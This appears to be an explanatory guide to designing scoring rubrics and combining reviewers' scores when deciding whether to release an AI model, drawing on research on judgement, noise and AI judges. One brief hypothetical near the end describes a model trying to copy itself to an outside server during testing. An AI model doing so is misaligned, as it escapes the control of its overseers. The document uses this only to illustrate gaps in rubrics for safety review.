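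The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. But some prompts about self-harm are much worse than others, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could count as inconsistent.

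The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an appendix's simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. If the 18.6% combines these counts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some borderline verdicts would surely have changed with a random half of the annotators too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

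The less consistent half of reviewers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so dropping inconsistent reviewers to reduce noise may unintentionally make the panel stricter. It is safer to find out first why they are inconsistent.

### When liking a model colours both scores

People tend to see a technology's risks as low when they see its benefits as high, and the reverse, even though a technology can be both very useful and very risky. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* reports that Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this pattern to how strongly people liked or disliked the technology. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes their preliminary data, in which information meant to raise a technology's perceived benefits lowered its perceived risks.

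Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested the idea with two experiments. In one, time pressure gave people less opportunity to analyse, and the inverse relation became stronger. In the other, people received information designed to change their overall feeling about something such as nuclear power, and their judgements of both its risks and its benefits changed. The researchers concluded that people often base both judgements on one feeling, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, largely replicated the second experiment, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

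The relation between judged risk and judged benefit is often weak. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of illegal file-sharing, reports that the correlations in Finucane and colleagues' work averaged −0.12 and ranged from 0.07 to −0.44. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) found the relation whether people judged risk and benefit together or separately, so putting the two on separate forms may not do much to remove it.

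The largest recent comparison for AI is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to each rate 15 of 71 scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. People who saw more benefit on average saw less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the experts. The much smaller *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) found correlations of −0.50 among participants in China and −0.34 among participants in Germany, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

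These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that a feeling about one AI system changed anyone's scores for it. Someone who expects AI to go well may have thought-out reasons to expect high benefits and low risks. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead compares the 71 topics and finds a correlation of −0.52. But some topics, such as criminals misusing AI, actually do combine high risk with little benefit. The weaker correlation among experts is mildly reassuring for safety reviews, though none of these people was reviewing a particular model.

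An organiser can test for the affect heuristic by adding irrelevant praise to some copies of a file. Suppose half the reviewers of Model Q also read that customers love its writing style, which has no bearing on biological misuse. If those reviewers give biological misuse a lower score than the others do, it is probably because they like the model in general.

### Recovering a reviewer's weights

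Policy capturing estimates how much each attribute actually counts in a person's judgements. The reviewer judges many files whose attributes vary. An analyst then uses regression to find the weights on the attribute scores that best predict those judgements, and compares these captured weights with the weights the reviewer states. Chen and colleagues summarise decades of such studies as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own weights.

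A small example uses four files: one with coding at +3, one with cyber misuse at −2, one with both and one with neither. Reviewers A and B read each file twice and give it an overall score, where a positive score favours release.

| File | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Coding only | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cyber misuse only | −1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

For both reviewers, adding coding raises the average score by 3 points, its full value, so its captured weight is 1. Adding cyber misuse lowers the average by 1 point, half its full value of 2, so its captured weight is 0.5. The regression can't distinguish the two reviewers, even though Reviewer A always counts cyber misuse at half weight, while Reviewer B gives it full weight but notices it only half the time.

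In general, under the assumptions of the adding-up model,

captured weight = probability of noticing the attribute × true weight

If A and B each read the same files several times, only B's scores change, and only on files that include cyber misuse. A reminder to look for cyber misuse also distinguishes them. If it makes B notice everything, B's captured weight for cyber misuse rises to 1, while A's stays at 0.5. An analyst with only one reading of each file might mistakenly conclude that B cares little about cyberattacks.

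If a reviewer overlooks every attribute equally often, all the captured weights shrink by the same proportion and their order stays correct. The order can be wrong when some attributes get less attention than others. *Differential attention to attributes in utility-theoretic choice models* found signs of uneven attention in a survey about programmes to reduce health risks. The attention people paid to an attribute depended on the mix of attributes in front of them. According to the study, researchers who ignore this can misjudge how much people value some attributes. Weights captured from one set of files may therefore not apply to another.

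The method also needs many files. In an audit with twelve files, estimating six weights and a baseline would leave only five spare observations. Using real models makes the weights harder to estimate, because a model that is better at coding is usually better at cyberattacks too, and the analyst can't tell from the regression which ability the reviewer responded to. Invented files can pair strong coding with weak cyber abilities, provided reviewers still find them believable.

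Brauner and colleagues ran a similar regression across people. Perceived benefit influenced experts' overall evaluations of AI about three times as much as perceived risk did, compared with about twice as much for the public. A review panel made up only of AI researchers might therefore give risk less weight than the public would want. But the regression describes the two groups, so it can't show how any individual expert weighs risk.

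### Stated and captured priorities

Chen and colleagues compared what people say they want from a chatbot with what they rate highly. The researchers used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven attributes, including safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The researchers measured each attribute from the text of the responses, for example by counting cautionary phrases to measure safety.

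When people called an attribute more important, their ratings were hardly any more strongly associated with its text measure. The average effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Response length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that people do know their own priorities when they tried a different measure. This one counted a model as safe if other participants had found its responses safe. By this measure, people rewarded the attributes they had called important, by an average of 0.93 points. But each model's reputation was very similar across the seven attributes, as it would be if people simply liked some models more than others. After the researchers removed this general component, the effect fell to 0.29 points.

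Much of the apparent gap between stated and captured priorities may therefore come from poor measurement. The researchers learned almost nothing about whether people found a response safe by counting its cautionary phrases. Similarly, a safety reviewer who says that deception matters most may seem to ignore it if the analyst's score for deception measures something else.

People's concrete requests were a better guide to how much weight they gave length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight in their ratings. An organiser might also learn more by asking "Would you restrict a model that finds 90% of known software flaws?" than by asking how important cyber risk is, although the study didn't test such questions.

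Chen and colleagues also tried to capture each person's weights. People had a median of six conversations each, and the weights from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with those from the other half. The correlations were almost as low in simulations where people had stable differences of the size the researchers had estimated, so the result doesn't show that people had no stable priorities. With so few judgements, a mismatch between one reviewer's stated and captured weights is very weak evidence that the reviewer lacks self-knowledge.

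### Separating perception from priorities in AI judges

AI judges can supply far more judgements than people can. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate questions, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. The paper uses "perception" for the answers about attributes and "prioritisation" for how much each attribute influences the overall choice.

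The main analysis of agreement covers 19 judges, because the other two often favoured a response for its position. When two judges preferred the same response overall, they agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons. When they preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9%. In one example, the judges split 8 to 11 over which workout plan was better, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases. They agreed 93% of the time on attributes and 58% of the time on the overall choice, though the researchers had selected both the cases and the attributes.

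Agreement was high on average but much lower on some important attributes. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66% about which had the correct final answer and 64% about which was more factually accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The analysis counts an attribute only if each judge gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, so it leaves out the least consistent judgements.

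Cao and colleagues used policy capturing to study each judge's priorities. The estimated weights for each judge were very stable from one half of the data to the other, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but they differed between judges. For instance, one version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These differences remained when the researchers used the same attribute judgements for every judge, so differences in how the judges perceived the attributes can't fully explain them.

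Stable weights don't rule out random attention. If a judge overlooks correctness in 30% of its overall choices, its captured weight for correctness will be about 0.7 times the true one in any large sample. Separate questions about 87 attributes make a judge consider each one, but nothing makes it consider them all when it chooses a winner. Repeated overall choices on the same pairs would help show how much of the difference between judges comes from attention.

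The study also tested something like a reminder by giving four judges a rubric that named six attributes. These attributes predicted the reference labels, which were mostly human preferences or benchmark answers. With the rubric, each judge's agreement with the labels rose by between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points. For three judges, the captured weights also moved closer to those that best predicted the labels. The fourth judge's weights moved slightly further away, so the rubric improved its choices without giving it the intended priorities.

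## Writing a scoring rubric for risk and usefulness

A rubric is a written list of attributes to score, with a scale for each one and sometimes a rule for combining the scores. A good one reduces the disagreement that arises when reviewers overlook attributes, interpret them differently or use the scale differently. It can't settle how much a cyberattack matters compared with a medical discovery, but it can show that this is what reviewers disagree about.

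### Choosing the attributes

A list of attributes reduces random differences in what reviewers consider, because a reviewer who has to enter a score for cyber misuse can't easily forget it. The organiser can decide what to include by asking whether any plausible score for an attribute could change the verdict. The list needs benefits as well as risks, since a list of risks alone pushes reviewers towards "restrict".

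Scoring each extra attribute takes reviewers more time. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 statements for evaluating how companies manage AI risks in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. Practitioners told them that many people wanted something coarser, so they grouped the statements into nine topics that an evaluator can score instead. Grouping again leaves what evaluators consider partly to chance, because someone who gives one score for "measuring risk" may think of security and forget fairness.

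The statements describe things an evaluator can check, such as whether the company regularly documents bias in its systems, rather than making general claims such as "Our AI systems are fair". Specific wording also helps when scoring models, because reviewers are more likely to agree on what "help with breaking into computer systems" means than on what "cyber safety" means.

A fixed list can also make every reviewer overlook the same unlisted danger, so the whole panel may agree and be wrong. The organiser can end the form with an open row for anything important that the other rows missed, and circulate the answers before anyone gives a verdict. Answers in that row will depend partly on what each reviewer happens to notice, but this is an acceptable drawback if the row reveals a new danger.

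### Counting each concern once

Suppose the organiser adds "software engineering" to Model Q's six attributes without noticing that it covers the same tests as "coding". One reviewer gives each row +3, so the sum rises from −1 to +2 and the verdict changes from "restrict" to "release". Another notices the overlap, gives the new row 0 and still says "restrict". If every reviewer scores both rows, they agree, but coding counts twice, which nobody intended.

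To prevent this, the organiser can compare the rows in pairs, look for test results that would raise both scores, and assign each of those results to one row. A result about finding software flaws can still count once as a benefit and once as a risk. Checking takes longer as the list grows, since six rows make 15 pairs and 65 make 2,080.

Scores for different qualities can also overlap because of how the reviewer judges them. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, scores for simplicity and for keeping the original meaning had a correlation above 0.8 when AI judges gave them and 0.25 when human raters did. The AI judges apparently based both scores on one overall judgment of each text. Researchers who study rating call this a halo effect, and it resembles the affect heuristic.

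Scoring each row separately seems to help. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), AI judges graded Brazilian exam essays on five skills. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate request, the halo fell for five of them, and the median correlation across the six dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory and didn't include human judges. Human reviewers could do something similar by scoring one attribute for every model before starting on the next, but with six attributes they would have to open each file six times.

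### Separating risk from usefulness

Each row should measure either a risk or a benefit, not both. If a single row covered "effect on cybersecurity", a model that earned +3 for helping defenders and −2 for helping attackers would score +1, the same as a harmless model that helps defenders slightly. A decision-maker who saw only the +1 wouldn't know that the first model might need stronger safeguards.

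A reviewer who likes a model may score it favorably on both risk and usefulness, even when the rubric puts them in separate rows. Having different people score each is a stronger safeguard. It makes most sense when the two scores need different expertise, as when a virologist scores risk and a working chemist scores usefulness, or when some reviewers have a stake in the release. The two groups should also get different files, because a risk reviewer who reads ten pages about the model's scientific discoveries may still come to like it.

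Splitting the panel so that different people score risk and usefulness can change the verdict if one group gives larger scores than the other. When a reviewer who scores both gives scores 20% larger than everyone else's, Model Q gets 7.2 for usefulness and −8.4 for risk, and the verdict is still "restrict". If only the usefulness reviewers give larger scores, the sum is 7.2 − 7 = +0.2, and the verdict becomes "release". Splitting also leaves fewer people to score each attribute. A small panel, or one with vague anchors, may do better to have the same people score risk and usefulness in two sessions some days apart.

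### How many points each scale should have

Reviewers have to give the same score to models they can tell apart if the scale has too few points. If it has too many, they have to choose between scores whose difference nobody has explained, so one reviewer's 6 may be another's 7, and one person's scores may vary more from day to day.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items on three scales.

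| Scale | Reliability of the average of 12 people (ICC) | Agreement between people and AI models (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The human panel's reliability hardly varied between scales, though averaging twelve people's ratings makes the differences look smaller. The ICC for one person, estimated from the same figures, is about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. People and AI models agreed most on the 0–5 scale in four of the six tasks, but 0–10 was best for judging chatbot answers and 0–100 for judging whether sentences had similar meanings. With only 25 items per task, some of these differences may be chance. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the scale more than the number of distinct scores.

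The number of scores that someone can describe puts a practical limit on the length of a scale. The developers of the language model Salamandra tried to write five descriptions for each quality they wanted to judge. They switched to two for some qualities because, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), five steps were too fine even for experts to apply accurately. Very short scales have problems too. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean writing rubric in which one row had printed scores of only 0 and 5. In the AI group, 70 of 72 ratings were 5, so the row could hardly distinguish one essay from another. Other rows described only the lowest and highest scores, and readers had to guess what the scores in between meant.

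Model Q's scores range in size from 0 to 3, so each attribute needs four descriptions. With so few points, a small difference of opinion can move a model near the boundary between two scores by a third of the scale.

### Writing the anchors

An anchor is a description or example that fixes what a given score means. Anchors address disagreements that arise when reviewers interpret an attribute differently or use the scale differently. Here are two complete rows of a rubric for Model Q, shown as columns to fit the page. The details are invented, and a real organiser would need a security specialist and a scientist to write them.

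| | Cyber misuse (risk) | Research help (usefulness) |
|---|---|---|
| What to score | The hardest attack that users complete in at least 2 of 10 attempts with the model, but in fewer than 2 of 10 without it | The hardest task that the model completes in at least 7 of 10 attempts, with only minor corrections from a specialist |
| Conditions | IT workers who have never written an attack; 40 hours per attempt; practice systems; safeguards on | Scientists working in their own field; 40 hours per attempt; safeguards on |
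| **0** | None of the attacks below | None of the tasks below |
| **1** | Breaking in through a known flaw with attack code that is already public | Finding and accurately summarising the published work on a question that the scientist sets |
| **2** | Breaking in through a known flaw for which no attack code is public | Choosing and carrying out a sound analysis of data that the scientist supplies |
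| **3** | Breaking into fully updated, widely used software through a flaw that nobody had reported | Answering an open question with a result that two independent specialists judge to be new and correct |
| Not enough evidence | No suitable test of this version | No suitable test of this version |
| Evidence to cite | The test, the number of successes and the page in the file | The test, the number of successes and the page in the file |
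| Leave out | Attacks that the model starts without being asked (open row) | Building software products (coding); mistakes in everyday tasks (reliability) |

Within each row, only the difficulty of the task changes from one score to the next. If the anchor for 2 described a harder attack and the anchor for 3 described more victims, reviewers wouldn't know how to score an easy attack on many people. The required success rates differ because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a scientist can't rely on a model that usually fails. The 7-in-10 requirement means the research row partly measures reliability, so the reliability row should use other tests.

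Now compare a badly written row:

> Cybersecurity: the model poses cyber risks and has weak safeguards. 0 = not really, 1 = somewhat, 2 = significantly, 3 = extremely.

Suppose IT workers used Model Q to try to break in through known flaws with no public attack code. They succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the safeguards off and two of ten with them on. Without the model they never succeeded, and they never found an unreported flaw. The first reviewer thinks eight successes are a significant risk and gives a 2. The second notices that the row requires both cyber risks and weak safeguards, decides that safeguards that stopped six of the eight attacks aren't weak, and gives a 0. With Model Q's other scores, the first reviewer's verdict is "restrict" and the second's is "release". Both read the whole file carefully, so reminding them to do so wouldn't help. With the longer row, both would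 give a 2, because users succeeded in two of ten attempts with the safeguards on.

Anchors this specific take specialists' time, and they go out of date. Once every new model scores 3 for cyber misuse, reviewers can't use that row to tell them apart, but changing the anchors makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Developers can also train a model to do well on whatever the anchors mention.

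### What anchors did in a study of medical answers

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) presents a rubric for harmful language in chatbots' answers to patients, with six categories, each scored from 0 to 5 using written anchors. In the category for treatment instructions, suggesting a saline rinse scores 1 and telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5. Three AI judges applied the rubric to 1,200 answers, and Doshi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement).

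| Category | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions about treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-risk medicines | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that the first four categories have explicit cues in the wording, such as "400 mg" or "call 911", while the last two require clinical judgement. Judges can therefore disagree a great deal even with written anchors. Because all six categories had anchors, the study doesn't show how much anchors improve agreement.

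The last two categories had wording cues too: a list of high-risk medicines and a list of cautious words, such as "may" and "typically", that stop a claim from counting as overconfident. But the judges also had to decide whether an answer gave advice about the medicine or only mentioned it, and whether a sentence was a definitive medical claim. For both categories, alpha was about as low for whether the category applied as for how severe the case was. A rubric may therefore need a clearer rule for when a row applies before it needs better anchors. Rare verdicts may also have lowered alpha.

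The anchors didn't make the judges equally harsh either. When the three judges scored the same 200 answers from one chatbot for overconfidence, their averages were 0.27, 0.75 and 1.07. Sunkavalli found the same problem among twelve AI judges using one rubric, whose average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

An organiser can have judges score some cases that already have agreed scores, then correct for each judge's usual harshness. In Sunkavalli's essay data, using ten such cases reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained, because the correction can't fix disagreements about particular essays. Rewording the English rubric also changed which judges were harshest, so an organiser should keep the wording fixed once scoring starts.

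### Allowing "not enough evidence"

If no one has tested Model Q's cyber abilities, a reviewer who can only give a score from 0 to 3 has to guess. One reviewer might give a 0 because there is no evidence of danger, which makes the sum +1, while another might assume the worst and give a 3, which makes it −2. They reach opposite verdicts because of one missing test. A "not enough evidence" option prevents this and spares reviewers from inventing an opinion.

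Dotan and colleagues have evaluators distinguish between finding no evidence that a company does something and finding evidence that it doesn't. Evaluators can also mark a statement as not applicable. These distinctions matter even more in a risk row, where 0 is the best score. If a blank counted as 0, a developer could lower its model's risk score by not running the test.

Reviewers may also choose this option because they want to avoid a difficult score. To discourage that, the form can require them to name the missing test and give the range of scores they consider possible, such as 1 to 3. The decision-maker then knows which test to commission and whether its result could change the verdict.

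### The evidence behind each score

For each score, the reviewer should cite the passage or test result that most influenced it. Doshi had the AI judges copy out the words that triggered a score and give a reason. Citing evidence makes it harder to score on a general impression and helps the organiser find out why two scores differ. If two reviewers cite the same test but give scores of 1 and 3, the anchor probably needs rewriting. If they cite different tests, one of them may have missed something or been given a different file.

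Reviewers should write down the evidence before the score, since people can invent convincing reasons for a choice afterwards. They also shouldn't see anyone's earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges graded answers from 0 to 5 after seeing randomly chosen scores that looked like a previous judge's. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. (This "anchoring" is a pull towards a number that someone has just seen, and has nothing to do with a rubric's anchors.)

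Citations probably take the most time of any part of a rubric. If seven reviewers each score twelve files on six attributes, they give 504 scores, or 72 each. At five minutes per citation, citing evidence for every score adds six hours to each reviewer's work.

### Two rubrics in use

Two organisations have published large assessments of AI safety with named criteria. Both grade companies rather than individual models, so only their design is useful here. Earlier, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading companies' safety policies from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete.

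Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, went further in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) and scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies in the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The index assesses test results, incidents and whistleblower protections as well as policies.

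| | SaferAI's assessment | The institute's index |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 65, in four areas, with fixed weights | 37 indicators in six areas, with weights left to each reviewer |
| Scale | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% for each criterion | A+ to F for each area |
| Scorers | One researcher for three areas and another for the fourth; two more checked every score | Seven outside experts, each grading only some areas |
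| Reasons | A quotation and a reason for every score | Written comments, quoted selectively in the report |
| Highest and lowest results | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
| Agreement between scorers | No figure in the method or limitations sections | No figure in the method section; individual grades confidential |

SaferAI's rubric is much more detailed. Each of its 65 criteria has its own checklist, though all of them share the same seven score descriptions. A score of 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed", and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them isn't always sharp. They wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for 780 scores, or roughly 130 words each, so readers can challenge any score. But readers can't tell how often two people would have given the same score independently, because the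 two checkers reviewed scores that someone else had already given, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The report discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, the company that came third.

The institute's reviewers had more freedom. The grading sheets contained the evidence and a scale based on absolute standards, but each expert decided which indicators mattered most in an area. Two experts could give a B and a D because they disagreed about the facts, the standard or the weights, and the published average would be a C in every case. The panel had also gained a new member since the previous edition. Without the individual grades, a reader can't tell whether a company's grade changed because of the company's actions or the change in the panel.

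In both assessments, different people scored different areas, so comparisons between areas are less reliable than comparisons between companies. The institute found that the industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI. That may well be true, but the experts who graded it may also have been harsher than the others.

The two assessments overlap on safety policies, where the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but relied on its own reviewers.

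| Company | SaferAI's overall score | The institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The order is almost the same, and only Meta and Google DeepMind change places. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the two assessments used some of the same material and some policies changed between them. The scores look very different, since most people would take 34% as a fail and B− as a decent result. SaferAI measured the policies against practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which it describes as an aspirational standard. Someone deciding whether a policy is good enough needs to know what the top of the scale represents.

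### How much judgement to leave to reviewers

Dotan and colleagues don't think that a rubric should remove as much variation as possible. They call the subjectivity of scoring "a feature, not a bug". They argue that no guidelines can cover every situation, so a rubric should help evaluators express and explain their judgement. They expected evaluators to vary widely in how they used the first version of their rubric.

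That position suits their main purpose, which is to help companies improve. A company that gets a 2 and a 4 for the same practice, each with good reasons, learns something from both. It suits a release decision less well, because when one reviewer would say "release" and another "restrict", the outcome depends on which of them happened to be available.

But very strict rules can lead judges to agree about the wrong thing. Doshi's rubric counts "Migraines last 4–72 hours" as an overconfident claim, but not "Migraines typically last 4–72 hours". Judges can apply that rule consistently, but a chatbot could satisfy it by adding "typically" to a dangerous falsehood. A clinician would notice the falsehood, so a rubric that excluded clinical judgement would be less useful despite being more consistent.

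An organiser can combine the anchors with reviewers' own judgment by having reviewers first give the score that the anchors imply, then letting them move it by one point if they write down why. The form records both scores. If reviewers often raise the score for cyber misuse for the same reason, the anchor is probably wrong. If they move it in different directions, they disagree, and the decision-maker should hear about it.

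## Turning scores from several reviewers into one verdict

If seven reviewers score Model Q on six attributes, the organiser must turn 42 scores into one verdict, "release" or "restrict". This takes one rule for combining each reviewer's scores and another for combining the results across reviewers. Changing either rule can change the verdict even if every score stays the same, so the organiser should choose both before the scores come in.

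### A sum, a veto or an overall judgement

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Model Q's sum is −1 when every attribute has a weight of 1. Doubling the weight of biological misuse would change the sum to −4, while doubling the weight of coding instead would change it to +2. A large enough benefit can always make up for a risk in a weighted sum, which many people find unacceptable when the risk is a catastrophe.

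Under a veto, any severe risk leads to a verdict of "restrict", however useful the model is. Capability thresholds work similarly, because a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards no matter how well it codes.

Suppose a risk counts as severe if it scores 3. Model Q's only severe risk is biological misuse, so a reviewer's verdict is "restrict" if they notice that risk and "release" if they don't. If each reviewer independently notices it with probability 0.7, two reviewers reach the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If a rubric raises that probability to 0.95, they agree 90.5% of the time.

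| Rule for Model Q | "Restrict" at 0.7 | Two reviews match at 0.7 | "Restrict" at 0.95 | Two reviews match at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 56.7% | 44.9% | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Veto on a risk of 3 | 70.0% | 58.0% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Veto on a risk of 3, otherwise the sum | 76.5% | 62.8% | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Veto on a risk of 2 or more | 97.3% | 94.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The veto produces more agreement than the sum because overlooking any of the other five attributes no longer matters. But the verdict then depends entirely on one score. If a fifth of reviewers give biological misuse a 2 instead of a 3, they say "release", and two fully attentive reviewers agree only 68% of the time. For a model whose benefits outweigh its risks by six points, the same one-point error would hardly matter under a sum but would still decide the verdict under a veto.

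If a risk score of 2 is enough for a veto, reviewers agree almost every time, but mainly because they have little left to decide. Most highly capable models would probably have at least one risk that high, so the organisation would restrict nearly all of them.

The third option is for the reviewer to score every row, then reach a holistic verdict without a formula. Scoring makes them less likely to forget the cyber results, and they can still respond to a danger that has no row. But they can be inconsistent, weighing the same six scores differently next month.

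### Simple formulas against experts

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared expert judgement with simple formulas. He studied 29 clinicians and trainees who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using the personality-test scores of 861 patients. For each person, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores that predicted that person's judgements. On average, these sums matched the true diagnoses slightly better than the people's own judgements did, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

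A formula can outperform the reviewer it copies because it has no occasion noise. Suppose an analyst captures the weights of a reviewer who notices each of Model Q's attributes with probability 0.7. Every captured weight is 0.7, so the formula gives Model Q a score of −0.7 and returns "restrict" every time, while the reviewer reaches that verdict in only 57% of reviews. The formula also copies the reviewer's consistent mistakes, such as overlooking cyber misuse more often than anything else.

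Robyn Dawes showed that the weights often don't have to be very good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that a sum with equal weights also did better than Goldberg's clinicians. People still had to choose the test scores and know whether a higher score on each should raise or lower the prediction, but they were poor at combining the scores in their heads.

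Goldberg could check each formula against real diagnoses, but nobody has a large collection of AI models with known rates of catastrophe. An organiser can therefore show that a formula for deciding whether to release a model is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

Weighting all criteria equally also works badly when some of them are trivial. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that names the wrong capital of France but outscores a correct one because it adds a heading and a friendly closing. They propose instead having an AI model compare the criteria two at a time and pick the more important one.

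A panel could also set its weights by comparing attributes in pairs. Suppose its members judge biological misuse more important than cyber misuse, and both more important than coding. If each "more important" counts as a ratio of 2, Yang and colleagues' calculation gives biological misuse 49% of the weight, cyber misuse 31% and coding 20%. If the panel had instead judged coding more important than biological misuse, but kept its other two judgments, its answers would have been circular and no set of weights could fit them. The method detects such contradictions and repeats the comparisons.

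Yang and colleagues report that these weights did better than equal weights on six benchmarks of chatbot answers, where the task was to pick the answer labelled as better. They didn't test the weights on whole models or on decisions about risk.

### Learning weights from reviewers' own verdicts

Policy capturing usually assumes that reviewers combine their scores on each criterion in a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) assumes only that raising the score on any criterion never lowers the overall rating. Its method fits a rule that meets this condition and stays close to a weighted sum when the data support one.

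They applied it to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 4 on contribution, soundness and presentation, then rated it overall from 0 to 10. A weighted sum predicted the overall ratings worse than every more flexible rule they tried. Reviewers gave little credit for a strong point in an otherwise weak paper. One extra point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the rating when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4.

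Weights from an ordinary regression can mislead if, for example, safety reviewers release a model only when it is safe in both biology and cybersecurity. Suppose they review twelve models, of which four are safe in both, five only in biology, one only in cybersecurity and two in neither. A regression on their verdicts gives biological safety a weight of 0.36 and cyber safety 0.77, although the reviewers treat the two alike. The difference comes entirely from the mix of models. Kitch and Shah prove that such errors can even reverse the criteria's order of importance.

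They also compared each ICLR reviewer's overall rating with the rating that reviewers in general would have given for the same three scores. In a simplified model of the conference, replacing each reviewer's own rating with the general one would have changed nearly 16% of decisions. Some of the differences may have been justified, since a reviewer might have seen a flaw that none of the three criteria covered. An organiser could use the comparison to choose which safety reviewers to question. Some conference organisers have used it in a similar way, to warn the people handling unusual reviews.

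Learning a flexible rule takes far more data than a safety panel normally has. When Kitch and Shah simulated a rule in which the lowest score decides, ordinary regression had 1.2 times the error of their method with 50 reviews and more than 13 times the error with 1,000. With twelve files, an organiser will do better by having the panel agree on a rule than by trying to infer one.

### Delaying the overall judgement

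A formula can only use what its author thought to include. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who generally favoured formulas, gave the well-known example of a formula that may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. For Model Q, the equivalent might be a test log in which the model tries to copy itself to an outside server. If the rubric has no row for that, the sum remains −1 whether or not the model tried this.

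People too often think a case is an exception that justifies overriding the formula. A reviewer who can set the formula aside whenever a case feels special brings back the noise it removed.

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol. The protocol draws on hiring research, which found that interviewers who rate a candidate on separate qualities do better than those who form a general impression. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed it mainly to reduce noise, according to *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from *Noise*.

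A panel reviewing Model Q would follow it like this:

1. The organiser lists the attributes before anyone sees the results. These are the "mediating assessments", because they come between the evidence and the verdict.
2. Reviewers score each attribute on its own evidence, comparing Model Q with other models where they can. They don't discuss release.
3. At the meeting, the panel takes one attribute at a time. Everyone gives a score privately, the group discusses the differences, and everyone scores again.
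4. When all six scores are on the table, the panel discusses the verdict, and members may now use their intuition.

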